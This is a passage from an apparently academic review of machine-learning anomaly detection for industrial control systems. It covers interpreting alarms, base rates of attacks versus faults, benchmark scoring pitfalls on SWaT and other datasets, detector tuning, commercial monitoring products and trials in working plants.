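Another objection to the premise about the semantic gap itself is that each input in process data belongs to a physical part of the plant. Detectors on computer networks, by contrast, often use quantities that engineers have calculated from the traffic, such as the average packet size over some period, and an analyst cannot go and look at an average. In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (2024), Fung, Zeng and Bauer conclude that an attribution, a ranking of the sensors and actuators by how much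 each contributed to an alarm, can show operators where to look without further interpretation.

This is an advantage over computer networks. An operator who learns that the level meter contributed most to an alarm can compare it with the flow meters or send somebody to the tank. With only the message "plant abnormal", the operator would have to start with all 51 sensors and actuators in SWaT.

However, the ranking may point to the wrong part, because controllers respond to false readings and the effects spread through the process. For example, when a falsified low level reading keeps the inlet valve open, the inflow meter shows water entering for much longer than usual. The meter is working properly, but its abnormal reading may put it at the top of the ranking. In tests by Fung and colleagues, the manipulated part ranked first in fewer than 39% of attacks.

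An attribution can locate an anomaly correctly without identifying its cause. When the tank's level reads 850 mm and the attribution correctly points to the valve, the valve may have jammed or an attacker may be holding it open. If the attribution correctly points to the meter instead, the meter may be broken or an attacker may be falsifying its reading.

Other researchers also see diagnosis as the unsolved part. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* cites the gap between reliable detection and practical diagnosis as the reason new methods are needed. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025), in *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, interviewed 18 practitioners and found that they often struggled with tasks beyond detection, such as diagnosing alarms.

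Sommer later worked on this problem in control systems, as a coauthor of a 2014 conference paper by Hadziosmanovic and colleagues. The paper argues that ordinary intrusion detection systems suit control systems badly because they ignore what the data means for the process. For example, a network monitor may record only that a controller has received the number 950. An engineer knows that this number is a tank's new upper limit and that the tank overflows at 900.

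### The two readers of an alarm

An alarm may need two readers, the control-room operator and the security analyst, and they need different answers from it.

The operator has to keep the process safe, so they most urgently need to know the plant's true state. In the tank example, they need to know whether the true level is 850 mm or 650 mm. If it is 850 mm and rising by 21 mm a minute, the tank will overflow at 1,200 mm in about 17 minutes. The operator can find out later whether the valve has jammed or an attacker is holding it open, because the first step in both cases is to shut off the inflow by hand.

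The difference matters soon afterwards, because an attacker can react to the operator's countermeasures, for instance by switching off the pump or falsifying the next reading. A jammed valve stays jammed until somebody repairs it, but installing a new valve will not keep an attacker out.

The security analyst wants to know whether somebody caused the event, how they got in and what else they can reach. Most of the evidence is outside the process data, in login records, network traffic and changes to the controllers' programs. In office networks, analysts look for indicators of compromise, which are traces of an intrusion such as a known malicious file or address. Asiri, Arunasalam and colleagues (2025), in *Frontline responders*, call for rethinking these indicators for industrial control systems, where the office ones fit poorly.

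Even analysts may disagree about how to respond to an alarm. *A Comparative Study of SOC Models for OT* compares security operations centres for offices, for plants and for both. All aim to detect and respond to threats in time, but they differ in their priorities, the equipment they monitor and the constraints on their response. An analyst with an office background may want to disconnect a suspicious computer immediately, but in a plant that could leave the operator without a working screen.

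A useful report for the operator might therefore read, "Level is rising but no water is flowing in. Do not rely on the level meter." A more useful one for the analyst would be, "At 14:02, a computer that had never sent commands before wrote a new value to the tank's controller." An attribution that names the level meter supplies some of the first report but almost none of the second. A method could thus close the semantic gap for one reader but not the other.

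The operator often has to decide whether to call the analyst, and that decision depends on how likely it is that an alarm means an attack.

### Fifty faults and one attack

Now suppose the detector raises no false alarms, so something is really wrong every time it sounds. In this example, which again uses illustrative numbers, the plant has 50 faults and one attack a year, and the detector raises exactly one alarm for each. That makes 51 alarms a year, about one a week, and only one of them, or about 2%, is an attack. An operator who always assumes a fault will be right 50 times a year and wrong once.

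To improve on this, the operator needs evidence that is more likely in one case than in the other. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, has a convenient form for odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if there is an attack, divided by the probability of seeing it if there is a fault.

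Suppose a valve is open when it should be closed. If the level and flow readings are equally likely whether the valve has jammed or an attacker is holding it open, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1:50. A more accurate model of the process would not change this. It could make the operator more certain that the valve is open at the wrong time, but both explanations predict that equally well.

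Process data is sometimes more informative. Several meters freezing at the same moment is probably stronger evidence of an attack, or of a failure in some part they share, than of several separate faults. The calculation applies only when the readings are the same in both cases.

The operator now gets evidence from a different source, the network records, which show that an unknown computer sent a command to the valve's controller shortly before the alarm. Suppose such a record appears in 50% of attacks and 0.5% of faults. The likelihood ratio is 50 / 0.5 = 100, and the new odds are 1:50 × 100 = 100:50, or 2:1 in favour of an attack.

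Counting cases gives the same result. Over 100 years, the plant would have 5,000 faults and 100 attacks. The record would appear in 25 of the faults and 50 of the attacks, so two out of three alarms with such a record would be attacks.

The table shows how the odds change with the strength of the evidence, starting from 1:50 each time.

| Likelihood ratio | Odds of attack to fault | Probability of attack |
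|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1:50 | 2% |
| 10 | 1:5 | 17% |
| 50 | 1:1 | 50% |
| 100 | 2:1 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 20:1 | 95% |

The starting odds matter just as much. If there is one attack every ten years instead of one a year, the odds start at 1:500, and the same network record raises them only to 1:5.

The absence of a suspicious record also lowers the odds of an attack, to about 1:100. Over the 100 years, the other 50 attacks leave no such record, and neither do 4,975 faults. An operator who calls the analyst only when there is a suspicious record would miss half the attacks.

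The multiplication is valid only if the new evidence is independent of the process data for a given cause. A second detector that uses the same sensor readings will often agree with the first for the same reason, so its agreement adds little. The timing of the evidence also matters, because after a valve fails, a technician may well connect a laptop to the controller to find out why. If unknown computers showed up in 5% of faults instead of 0.5%, the likelihood ratio would drop to 10 and the odds to 1:5.

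If an alarm has a 2% chance of being an attack, calling the analyst every time means about 50 needless calls for each attack. The operator should still call if missing the attack would do more harm than those calls, which may well be true for a waterworks that supplies a city. A plant could therefore tolerate the semantic gap if its detector raised only one alarm a week, although each alarm would take up both an operator's and an analyst's time.

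The same evidence is much less useful when there are many false alarms. If the 31,500 false alarms a year from the earlier calculation are added to the 50 faults, the odds that an alarm is an attack are roughly 1:31,600. The suspicious network record raises those odds to about 1:316 if it is as rare during false alarms as during faults. This fits Sommer and Paxson's view that the difficulties make each other worse.

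### Evaluation at unrealistic attack rates

Much of this is missing from benchmark scores because attacks are far more common in benchmark recordings than in real plants. A detector that raised one alarm for each of the 36 attacks in SWaT and four false alarms over the same four days would have a precision of 36 / 40 = 90%. In a plant with one attack a year, the same detector, still detecting every attack and raising one false alarm a day, would have a precision of 1 / 366, or about 0.3%.

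Results can also depend on details of the test. *Where Does Detection Fail?* reports how changing the model in a detector affected its average precision, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds. The same change reduced the score from 0.573 to 0.452 or raised it to 0.593, depending on the setup of the normal reference. The paper also found that a detector may rank attacks above normal operation more reliably and still lack a well-chosen alarm threshold.

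Realistic attacks are also hard to produce. Blakely wrote the altered values into finished recordings, so the controllers could not respond to them as they would in a running plant. Blakely could not determine whether this made the attacks easier or harder to detect.

Finally, a recording without a label for faults cannot be used to measure the semantic gap. A detector tested on it gets full credit for an alarm during an attack, even if an operator would have taken that alarm for a broken valve. Even if the detector scored perfectly, the odds between fault and attack would still be 1:50.

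## Benchmark experiments on whether published results carry over

A detector's published score usually comes from one recording of one plant, but an operator considering the detector needs to know how it would perform in a different plant, against other attacks and after months of use. Several groups have tested this by re-running published detectors under changed conditions. Their results also limit how much of the rarity of deployment the semantic gap can explain, because a detector that misses the attack or raises alarms all day has failed before anyone tries to interpret its alarms.

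### SWaT and the gas pipeline

The two public recordings that researchers use most are SWaT and the gas pipeline dataset, and they test quite different abilities.

The SWaT plant treats water in six stages, from intake through chemical dosing, filtration, dechlorination and purification to disposal. One PLC runs each stage, and a supervisory system stores the readings. The recording dates from December 2015. Wolsing used one file of 495,001 readings for the seven normal days and another of 449,919 for the four days with attacks. At one reading a second, the files cover about 5.7 and 5.2 days, so they do not quite match those periods.

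In SWaT, the attackers sat between a stage's PLC and the supervisory system. In one attack on the first tank, they forced the inlet valve open, and the water rose above its usual maximum of about 800 mm. The label returned to "normal" as soon as the attack ended, although the level stayed too high for a while. The benchmark therefore counts an alarm during that time as a false positive, even though the level is still abnormal. The researchers carried out each attack only once, so the dataset can't be used to tell whether a detector finds a certain kind of attack reliably or by luck.

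The gas pipeline is much smaller. A pump, a release valve and a pressure sensor exchange Modbus messages with a PLC that keeps the pressure constant. Researchers launched 35 types of attack, such as flooding the network or changing the target pressure, and repeated them many times with small variations. They labelled every packet, but the dataset has no separate attack-free part, so it suits supervised detectors better than those that only learn from normal operation.

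Both datasets label all data as either normal or attack. Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026), in *Between Zeros and Ones*, argue that such labels hide how differently attacks behave. They instead describe the readings in SWaT and two other datasets by five patterns: drift, spike, oscillation, repetition and switching. A single score for "attacks" averages over these patterns, so a detector that is good at catching spikes may do well on one dataset and badly on another that has more drift.

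### How scoring rules inflate results

Lamberts and colleagues found that one long attack accounts for 63% of all attack readings in the SWaT dataset. This distorts any score that counts each reading separately. A detector that flagged every reading of that attack and nothing else would have an F1 score of about 0.77, while one that flagged every reading of all the other attacks and nothing else would score about 0.54.

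- Detector A finds the long attack from beginning to end and misses the other 35. Its recall is 0.63 and its F1 is 0.77.
- Detector B finds the other 35 from beginning to end and misses the long one. Its recall is 0.37 and its F1 is 0.54.

The same thing happens with real detectors. When Wolsing re-ran Kim and colleagues' neural network, the network found 27 of the 36 attacks but missed the long one, and its F1 was 0.18. A far simpler detector, which only checks how long a value stays the same, found 14 attacks and had an F1 of 0.81.

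Accuracy is even less informative, since a detector that never raises an alarm reaches 0.88 on SWaT.

Some researchers try to correct for long attacks with point adjustment, which counts every reading in an attack as detected if the detector raises an alarm on any of them. This can give high scores to a detector that raises alarms at random. The SWaT test file has roughly 54,000 attack readings and 396,000 normal ones. A program that raised an alarm on one reading in 1,000, chosen at random, would flag about 54 attack readings and 396 normal ones, but point adjustment would also count every other reading in the attacks it hit as detected.

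1. Counted by readings, the program gets about 54 attack readings right and raises 396 false alarms. Its precision is 0.12, its recall 0.001 and its F1 0.002.
2. The longest attack has about 34,000 readings, so around 34 of the random alarms fall inside it.
3. With point adjustment, all 34,000 readings count as found. Precision rises to 0.99, recall to at least 0.63 and F1 to at least 0.77.

Several published detectors score about the same F1 without the adjustment. *Where Does Detection Fail?* cites earlier criticism of the rule and does not apply it.

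Newer measures treat an attack as one event with a beginning and an end, but they also have problems. Lamberts and colleagues compared five published detectors on SWaT and added a sixth that decided by coin toss. The coin toss scored higher than two of the published detectors on one of the newer measures, the affiliation F1 score. Another detector, Invariant, came first on many measures, but Lamberts and colleagues thought it the least usable because a plot of its alarms over time showed so many short false ones. By Wolsing's count, it raised 185 false alarms over the 125 hours of the test file, about one every 40 minutes. Lamberts and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough and recommend plotting the alarms as well.

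### Forty-eight thousand attack examples, or three

The gas pipeline dataset has enough examples of each attack to measure how much a supervised detector depends on them. Wolsing and colleagues did this in an experiment that Wolsing included in his dissertation. They trained two standard classifiers, a random forest and a support vector machine, which looks for a boundary between normal and attack packets.

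The researchers first used the usual random split, with 80% of the packets for training and 20% for testing, and repeated this five times with different splits. Then they removed all but one of the attack packets from the training data and added the others back step by step, keeping the normal packets the same.

With all 48,049 attack packets, the random forest had a recall of 0.987 and a precision of 0.998. With 5,000, its recall was about 0.44, and with fewer packets recall fell even faster. The support vector machine had a lower initial recall of 0.924 and precision of 0.885, and its recall declined in much the same way. Precision hardly changed for either model, presumably because the amount of normal data stayed the same.

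Recall rose almost linearly between 5,000 and 48,000 packets. If the classifier had learned what makes a packet malicious, recall should have climbed quickly and then levelled off, because the thousandth example of an attack adds little to the first hundred. Wolsing and colleagues interpret the steady climb as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the classifier recognises only the exact misbehaviour it has already seen.

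The next experiments looked at single types of attack. One type clears the memory registers of a device, and the random forest detected it perfectly after three examples, probably because the attack uses a Modbus command that never occurs in normal operation. The support vector machine did not learn this. Another type falsifies the sensor readings in the messages, and both classifiers' recall was still rising when the examples ran out.

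This result is awkward for a plant because a hand-written rule forbidding the unused command could also catch the attack that was easy to learn, while the attack that was hard to learn is the kind an operator may mistake for a broken sensor.

Random splitting also makes the published results look better than they are. The researchers repeated each attack, so the test packets closely resemble packets in the training data. Kus and colleagues had earlier found that supervised detectors generalise poorly to attacks missing from their training data, and the attack that matters in a plant is likely to be new.

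Wolsing and colleagues conclude that supervised detectors in their present form are unsuitable for real deployment. They tested two classifiers on one miniature pipeline, so the experiment does not rule out better designs. But it applies to a large part of the literature, because supervised detectors are most often tested on the gas pipeline data, usually with a random split.

### How much normal data is enough

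Detectors that learn only from normal operation need no attack examples. Wolsing and colleagues tested four of them: MinMax, Invariant, TABOR and the neural network of Kim and colleagues. Invariant searches the training data for equations that always hold, such as "if the inlet valve is open, the level rises", and raises an alarm when one fails. TABOR combines limits on each value, a model of how long the process normally stays in each state, and a statistical model of how the values depend on one another.

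They tested the detectors on three water-system datasets: SWaT; WADI, a water distribution testbed with 14 days of normal data; and BATADAL, a simulated distribution network with hourly readings for about a year. For each detector, they used the settings that had worked best, reduced the training data step by step and tested again.

On SWaT and BATADAL, about half of the training data was enough for nearly the best results. MinMax lost much of its performance only with less than about 40% of the data, and Invariant still did well on SWaT with 25%. On WADI, about 20% was enough for MinMax, but Invariant needed almost all of the data. Its score was still improving as the last of the data was added, so more than 14 days of training data might well have helped.

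Performance often fell suddenly as the training recording got shorter. Wolsing and colleagues suspect that the shortened recording had lost an event the detector needed to see, and this event seems to have differed between detectors. The scoring may explain part of the effect on SWaT, because missing the one long attack is enough to make F1 collapse. TABOR also lost performance at some intermediate lengths, because it had learned a different model from slightly different data.

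No one can therefore tell an operator in advance how long to record, because the amount of data needed depends on the combination of detector and plant. Real data have no labelled attacks to show when the detector has had enough training data. These results are also somewhat optimistic, since Wolsing and colleagues had used the attacks to choose the settings.

### Choosing settings without any attacks

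Every detector has settings that someone must choose before training, such as a threshold or the length of a time window. The detector MinMax has two and Invariant has ten. On a benchmark, researchers can try many combinations, compare their results with the labelled attacks and publish the best. The published figure then measures how well the detector can be tuned to those attacks. A plant without recorded attacks cannot tune a detector this way.

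To see how much the search matters, Wolsing and colleagues tried up to 10,000 random combinations for each detector and dataset. They had to stop earlier for some, such as Invariant on SWaT, where they tried 703 because a single version took up to eleven days to train.

The effect varied widely between detectors. On SWaT, MinMax had a median F1 of 0.80 and a best of 0.82, so almost any reasonable settings would do. Its published F1, obtained without tuning, was 0.78. TABOR's best F1 was 0.79, but its median was 0.15. An engineer who set up TABOR without labelled attacks would most likely get a detector that hardly works, even though its best result is close to MinMax's.

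Invariant's inventors reported a recall of 0.79 on SWaT and 0.47 on WADI. When Wolsing and colleagues tried to reproduce these results, their median recall was 0.70 on SWaT and 0.20 on WADI. They assume that the published figures came from tuning. Another group also had trouble finding settings that reproduced the published result.

Having many settings does not by itself make a detector hard to set up. Invariant has the most settings of the four and was still fairly stable on SWaT. In a smaller experiment in his dissertation, Wolsing varied the settings of one of the six networks in the detector of Kim and colleagues, and its F1 scores had a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.14 for TABOR. Fung and colleagues had found that detectors based on reconstruction error work well over a wide range of settings. Wolsing and colleagues see their results as contradicting this, because they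 tested a more varied set of detectors. Both findings can be true if neural networks of this kind are among the more stable detectors.

An obvious way around the problem is to tune a detector on a public benchmark and use the same settings in the plant. Wolsing and colleagues tested this by taking the ten best combinations from one dataset and applying them to another. (Where they had not tried exactly the same combination on the second dataset, they used the closest one.)

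| Detector | Tuned on | Used on | F1 with transferred settings | F1 with random settings | Best possible F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | SWaT | WADI | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| TABOR | WADI | SWaT | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

In these two cases, the transferred settings were a little better than random ones. Averaged over all cases, they were no better than random ones and scored 0.18 below the best possible result. All three datasets come from water systems and the same research centre. Transferring settings from a water plant to a refinery would probably be at least as hard.

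The loss would also be hard to notice. Operators can see that a detector is badly set when it raises too many alarms, but one that is set too loosely stays quiet, and they can't tell whether there were no attacks or it missed them.

### Simple detectors against complex ones

If complex detectors are hard to set up, it matters whether they find more. Wolsing compared four deliberately simple detectors with published ones on SWaT. All four work as MinMax does on the example tank, with a margin of half the learned range on each side, but each watches a different property of a single sensor or actuator:

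- MinMax uses the value itself.
- Gradient uses the speed at which the value changes.
- Steadytime uses how long the value stays the same.
- Histogram uses how often each value occurs within a time window.

Steadytime and Histogram work only for devices with at most ten distinct values, such as valves and pumps.

For the first comparison, Wolsing searched the literature up to April 2022 for papers that listed exactly which SWaT attacks their detectors had found. This yielded twelve complex detectors, most of them neural networks, which each found between 13 and 32 of the 36 attacks, averaging 25. Together, the four simple detectors found 27, more than eight of the twelve complex detectors each found. The simple detectors together missed no attack that all the complex ones found.

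This result may be due as much to SWaT as to the detectors. Many of its attacks push a value far outside its normal range, freeze it or make it jump, all of which can be detected without a neural network. The simple detectors would probably do much worse against an attack that stays within the usual limits. The best complex detectors did find five more attacks.

For the second comparison, Wolsing ran four published detectors himself, so he could also count false alarms. One of them, PASAD, looks for changes in the underlying pattern of a sensor's readings.

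| Detector | Attacks found (of 36) | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinMax | 24 | 7 | 0.78 |
| Gradient | 26 | 27 | 0.01 |
| Steadytime | 14 | 4 | 0.81 |
| Histogram | 13 | 0 | 0.78 |
| The four simple detectors together | 27 | 18 | 0.78 |
| Neural network of Kim and colleagues | 27 | 36 | 0.18 |
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 0.78 |
| PASAD | 16 | 14 | 0.45 |
| Invariant | 31 | 185 | 0.81 |

Two of the published detectors found fewer attacks here than in their own papers. TABOR found 20 instead of 24, and the neural network found 27 instead of 29. Different rules for counting an attack as found may explain some of the difference.

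The simple detectors do well in the table, especially on false alarms, but the comparison favours them because Wolsing left out seven of the 51 sensors and actuators that did not keep to the patterns of the training days. Other researchers do the same on SWaT, and he suggests that an expert could instead adjust a simple detector's limits by hand. But in a plant, nobody would know beforehand which devices would change their behaviour, and these seven would probably have caused more false alarms.

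Even with this help, the four together raised 18 false alarms in 5.2 days, about three and a half a day. That is far fewer than Invariant raised, but still over a thousand a year in a plant that may not be attacked at all in that time.

Alarms from simple detectors are easier to interpret because each one belongs to a single device. Of the 26 attacks that Gradient found, 21 set off an alarm at the device the attackers had manipulated. Part of the semantic gap therefore comes from choosing a complicated detector. Wolsing argues that researchers have adopted complicated designs with little justification.

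### One model for the whole plant

Lenz and colleagues, from the same university in Aachen as Wolsing, built one detector for both network traffic and process data. Their short 2026 paper, intended to start a discussion, describes three points where they ran into trouble.

The main approach was process mining, a technique that reconstructs the usual order of steps from a log of events. In early experiments, the detector found attacks in both kinds of data and did about as well as detectors that cover only one. But process mining needs a log of distinct events, so somebody has to sort continuous readings such as a water level into categories first.

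Lenz and colleagues compared three automatic ways of sorting readings into categories. Jenks and k-means divide the values into natural groups, while the quantile method puts the same number of readings into each category.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenks | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| k-means | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Quantiles | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

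The quantile method's recall rounds to 0.00, so it would miss practically every attack reading. Yet someone who cared most about avoiding false alarms would choose it for its precision.

The process-mining detector also has settings that require expert knowledge, such as the number of packets in one cycle of the control system. Lenz and colleagues tried a large language model, hoping it would need no settings, but it raised alarms almost constantly on SWaT, which made it impractical. They do not name the model, so the result may not hold for stronger ones.

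Language models may also do better on an easier task. The detector in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) classifies Modbus traffic from public datasets, not the state of a whole plant. It turns each record into a short text, which lets a second step quote the words that support the verdict. The paper compares it with supervised detectors on the same held-out test data. Such a test can show that a language model handles short records well, but not how it would do in a plant with different traffic.

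The last difficulty Lenz and colleagues describe is getting good training data. In their simulation, one of the three links they measured had less regular gaps between packets over radio than over a wire, even when the radio channel was in perfect condition. The average gap stayed at 100 milliseconds, but the standard deviation rose from 0.02 to 0.12.

Even a variation this small may trigger a detector that has learned very narrow limits from a very regular link. Suppose the detector accepts anything within three standard deviations of the average, which on the wired link means 99.94 to 100.06 milliseconds. If the gaps on the good radio link follow a bell curve, about 62% of them fall outside these limits. The detector would raise alarms constantly after a change that the plant's engineers consider a success.

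This calculation is an illustration, since real detectors may average over many packets. Lenz and colleagues report the change in timing but not a number of false alarms. Still, the calculation suggests that the regularity of control systems, which should make detection easier, can also make detectors fragile.

### When normal operation changes

*Where Does Detection Fail?*, published in August 2026, found a similar fragility without changing anything in the plant. It used the stored outputs of five detectors on three datasets, fifteen combinations in all. Four of the detectors use learned models such as neural networks, and the fifth, GeCo, derives a human-readable model of the process from normal data. The datasets were SWaT, WADI and HAI, the last of which comes from a testbed that combines a boiler, a turbine and a water treatment process with a simulated power grid.

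For each combination, they used the normal training data to calculate how large the detector's prediction errors usually are and how the errors of different sensors vary together. They call this the reference. A 5 mm error then counts more for a sensor that is usually predicted to within 1 mm than for one that is often off by 10 mm.

The alarm threshold was set so that 99% of the normal training readings were below it, so about 1% of later normal readings would be expected to cross it. On SWaT, between 78% and 80% did for the four detectors with learned models. At that rate, the alarm in a plant would be on for about 19 hours a day with nothing wrong. For GeCo, 1.3% of normal readings crossed the threshold.

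The training and test data come from the same plant and the same few weeks, so this shift in normal behaviour happened quickly. The study does not identify its physical cause. Some of it may be an after-effect of the attacks carried out during the test period.

One remedy is to keep updating the reference. The researchers recalculated it every hour from a 12-hour stretch of recent data and paused the updates while the detector was raising many alarms. They measured the effect with AUC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attack reading as more abnormal than a randomly chosen normal one, which is 0.5 for a detector that guesses.

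Over all fifteen combinations, constant updating noticeably improved four results and made nine worse. On WADI, the scores of three detectors rose by between 0.20 and 0.34. On SWaT, GeCo's score fell from 0.887 to 0.518, close to guessing, probably because one attack lasts almost ten hours and a detector that learns from the last 12 hours learns to classify a long attack as normal. The pause was meant to prevent this, and it did so for one detector but not for others.

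The researchers then updated the reference only where the errors had been high throughout the recording. This worked best, with an average AUC of 0.809, against 0.751 for never updating and 0.759 for always updating. But the decision rule uses the whole recording, which a running plant would not have yet. The rule also failed to carry over to recordings of a chemical batch process with faults, from the NoBOOM dataset. It selected 17 cases there for an update, and updating improved results in five and worsened them in eight. On BATADAL the rule selected no updates, and updating changed little.

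Adjusting the threshold is sometimes enough. For one detector on SWaT, a threshold based on recent data lowered the share of normal readings that raised an alarm from 80% to 3.3%, and the detector still found 71% of the attack readings. That rate still means about 47 minutes of false alarms a day. With the same change, another detector raised alarms on 10.4% of normal readings and found only 16% of the attack readings.

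HAI was the easiest of the three because its normal operation changed little. Even so, a threshold meant to flag 0.5% of normal readings flagged 2.19%. One detector had an AUC of 0.89 on HAI overall, but its AUC on the 50 individual attack periods ranged from 0.25 to almost 1. In the worst period, it scored most attack readings as more normal than normal operation.

### What a perfect explanation could not repair

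If every alarm came with a correct and complete explanation of its cause, operators could dismiss false alarms faster. In the earlier calculation, a plant had 86 false alarms a day, which took more than 14 hours to check at ten minutes each. If the explanations let operators dismiss each one in ten seconds, they would take about 14 minutes. Narrowing the semantic gap can therefore partly make up for a high false-alarm rate. But an alarm that is on for 19 hours a day is useless however well its cause is explained.

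Explanations might also help when a plant changes. If the alarm named the sensors whose normal readings had shifted, an engineer who knew about a new pump or a repaired valve could decide to retrain the detector. That would be safer than updating the detector automatically, which may train it to treat an attack as normal.

Explanations would not help with missed attacks, which raise no alarm to explain. Both simple and complex detectors have repeatedly missed four of the 36 attacks in SWaT, and attackers who know how a detector works may be able to evade it. Explanations also would not supply the thousands of attack examples that supervised detectors need, or show an engineer, before installation, which settings will work. A badly tuned TABOR would still find very little even if an operator correctly understood every alarm.

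## Monitoring products and trials in working plants

The detectors in the benchmark experiments mostly use process data, while commercial products seem to start from network traffic, although vendors publish little about them. *Securing Manufacturing Industrial Control Systems* (McCarthy, Powell and colleagues, 2020), a detailed public account from NIST, describes installing four commercial products in a laboratory, one at a time.

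### How commercial monitoring works

The laboratory contained two systems. In one, two robot arms loaded and unloaded simulated machining stations. The other was a simulated chemical plant with a real PLC. Two of the products, SilentDefense and CyberX, relied on copies of the network traffic and worked roughly as follows:

1. An engineer configures the network switches to send the product a copy of every message. The product only listens, so it does not interrupt the control system's own traffic.
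2. From these messages, the product compiles an inventory of the devices on the network.
3. It records the traffic for a time and keeps the result as a baseline of which machines communicate, how much, and with which protocols and commands.
4. From then on, it raises an alarm when a new device appears or the traffic departs from the baseline.
5. It also applies fixed rules, for example against unencrypted passwords, undefined Modbus commands and files that match known malware.

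A third product, SNOK, also puts small programs on the plant's computers to report things like logged-in users and USB sticks. The fourth is a data historian, which raises an alarm when a reading leaves the limits that engineers have set. It does not learn the limits itself.

CyberX has five "self-learning" functions that the user can switch on, so at least one commercial product learns some normal behaviour from data. McCarthy and colleagues write that users assume the baseline is normal when it is captured. If an intruder is already on the network then, the product treats the intruder's connections as normal.

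The team staged 53 incidents in all and reports that every product performed as expected. The incidents were chosen for the demonstration, so the results show that the products can raise alarms for incidents like these, but not how many needless alarms a factory would get in a year.

### Why a new connection is easier to interpret

Suppose an alarm shows that at 14:02 an unknown laptop sent a new program to the water tank's PLC. The operator can call the maintenance team and ask whether anyone is working on that PLC. If someone is, that may settle the matter within minutes. Otherwise, the security analyst already has the laptop's address, the time and the command.

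A phone call can't resolve an alarm about a tank level of 850 mm in the same way, because a valve can jam without anyone touching it. A PLC hardly ever receives a new program by accident, so the alarm about the laptop is much closer to a report that somebody can act on, even though it may come from a learned baseline.

Only alarms about who did what have this advantage. The experiment by Lenz and colleagues with a disturbed radio link showed that an alarm about irregular packet timing can be as ambiguous as one about an odd level. The phone call also works only if the plant knows who is working on its equipment. An attacker who takes over the engineers' usual workstation can send the usual commands from the usual address without deviating from the baseline.

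The eight incidents staged for the historian in the NIST laboratory included a failed door sensor, an overheated workcell and false process values sent to the PLC. An engineer had chosen each alarm limit, as with ordinary plant alarms, so an alarm could be interpreted, but only as information about the process. McCarthy and colleagues say that people would typically regard a deviation from such limits as an operational anomaly.

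### Detectors running live on a testbed

Researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, which runs SWaT, have connected their own process-data detectors to the running testbed. *Challenges in Machine Learning based approaches for Real-Time Anomaly Detection* (Ahmed, Raman and Mathur, 2020) lists 14 challenges they met. *Machine learning for intrusion detection in industrial control systems* (Raman, Ahmed and Mathur, 2021) reports further results.

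SWaT, which both papers call a live or operational plant, treats real water, but only about 19 litres a minute, and it has no customers. A city plant treating 100 million US gallons a day, the size Raman and colleagues use as an example, would handle about 14,000 times as much.

Some of the problems came from the data. The detectors had been trained on readings taken at regular intervals, but in live use the interval varied with the load on the server that collected them, and the detectors stopped performing as expected. Human error, transmission delays and lost packets also caused glitches that led to false alarms. The researchers added a filter that discards invalid packets before they reach the detector. They also made the detector wait until a discrepancy had lasted for a set time before raising an alarm, which also delays reports of real attacks.

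A model of one pH sensor tracked the readings closely during training, but the model's errors looked completely different in the live plant. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this mainly to incoming water with a different pH from the water used in training.

On SWaT data, 35% to 64% of the alerts from four standard methods that learn without attack labels were false alarms. A separate small neural network for each flow meter and level sensor found about 99.9% of the anomalies in those devices and raised no false alarms. However, this approach does not model how the devices affect one another, so it misses stealthy attacks that a comparison between devices might reveal.

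Ahmed and colleagues believe that a city-scale plant needs a detector that finds at least 99% of anomalies and raises fewer than one false alarm in six months. Blakely's budget of about three false alarms a day would allow more than 500 in the same period. Neither paper gives the length of a live run or the number of alarms raised per day, and researchers presumably looked at the alarms.

Raman and colleagues' experience also supports the semantic gap argument. They write that most detectors work like a black box and do not explain why an anomaly exists, where it is, or whether an attack or a faulty component caused it. They recommend that future detectors distinguish faults from attacks, but in their own paper they assumed that every anomaly came from an attack.

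### Worn valves and changed limits

Several of the false alarms on SWaT came from changes in how the testbed was operated over the years. In the 2015 recording, the level in one tank stayed between 800 and 1,000 mm. At a 2020 event on the testbed, the tank's operating range was 250 to 1,000 mm, so AICrit, a detector trained on the old data, raised false alarms.

The simple detector MinMax would have had the same problem. With its published margin of half the learned range, its limits would be 700 and 1,100 mm. If the level spent equal time at every height between 250 and 1,000 mm, it would be below the lower limit 60% of the time.

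A slowing valve caused more alarms. In 2015, the inlet valve of the first tank took 7 to 9 seconds to open or close, and AICrit learned how the inflow should respond at that speed. By 2020, it took 12 to 15 seconds. Raman and colleagues count the resulting alarms as false, although a worn valve is a fault.

Operators also deliberately change how plants run. They may alter a tank's limits to meet higher demand or save electricity, and a power grid may run differently during public holidays.

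Raman and colleagues recommend automatically retraining the detector when new data differs notably from old data. This would have handled the tank, whose operating range people had changed, but it would also have taught the detector that a slow valve is normal. They therefore suggest a separate mechanism that tells operators when a component's performance falls too far.

According to Blakely, the literature describes a regulatory burden for detectors at safety-critical sites, and an operator who moves a model to a different process has to retrain and requalify it.

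### Records and trials from working plants

Reports from plants that serve customers are rarer, and most are not about attacks. The clearest example of daily use is TAMIS, which checks next-day production forecasts at EDF, France's largest electricity producer (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026, *From Benchmarks to Production*). TAMIS compares each forecast's 48 half-hourly values with about three years of history. It sends experts a short daily report of the most abnormal cases, which they accept or reject.

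Before TAMIS, the main problem was the number of alarms. The experts said that its ranked report made it easier to decide what to examine. Vautier and colleagues also call its understandable features critical for adoption. These features describe each day by explicit properties, which the operational teams confirmed point fairly directly to physical causes. Most of the remaining false positives come from conditions unlike the training data.

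This account comes from the system's developers, who don't say how many alarms it raised or how long it was used. A daily report also suits forecasting better than a control room, because an expert can correct the next day's forecast in the afternoon, while the example tank could overflow in about 17 minutes.

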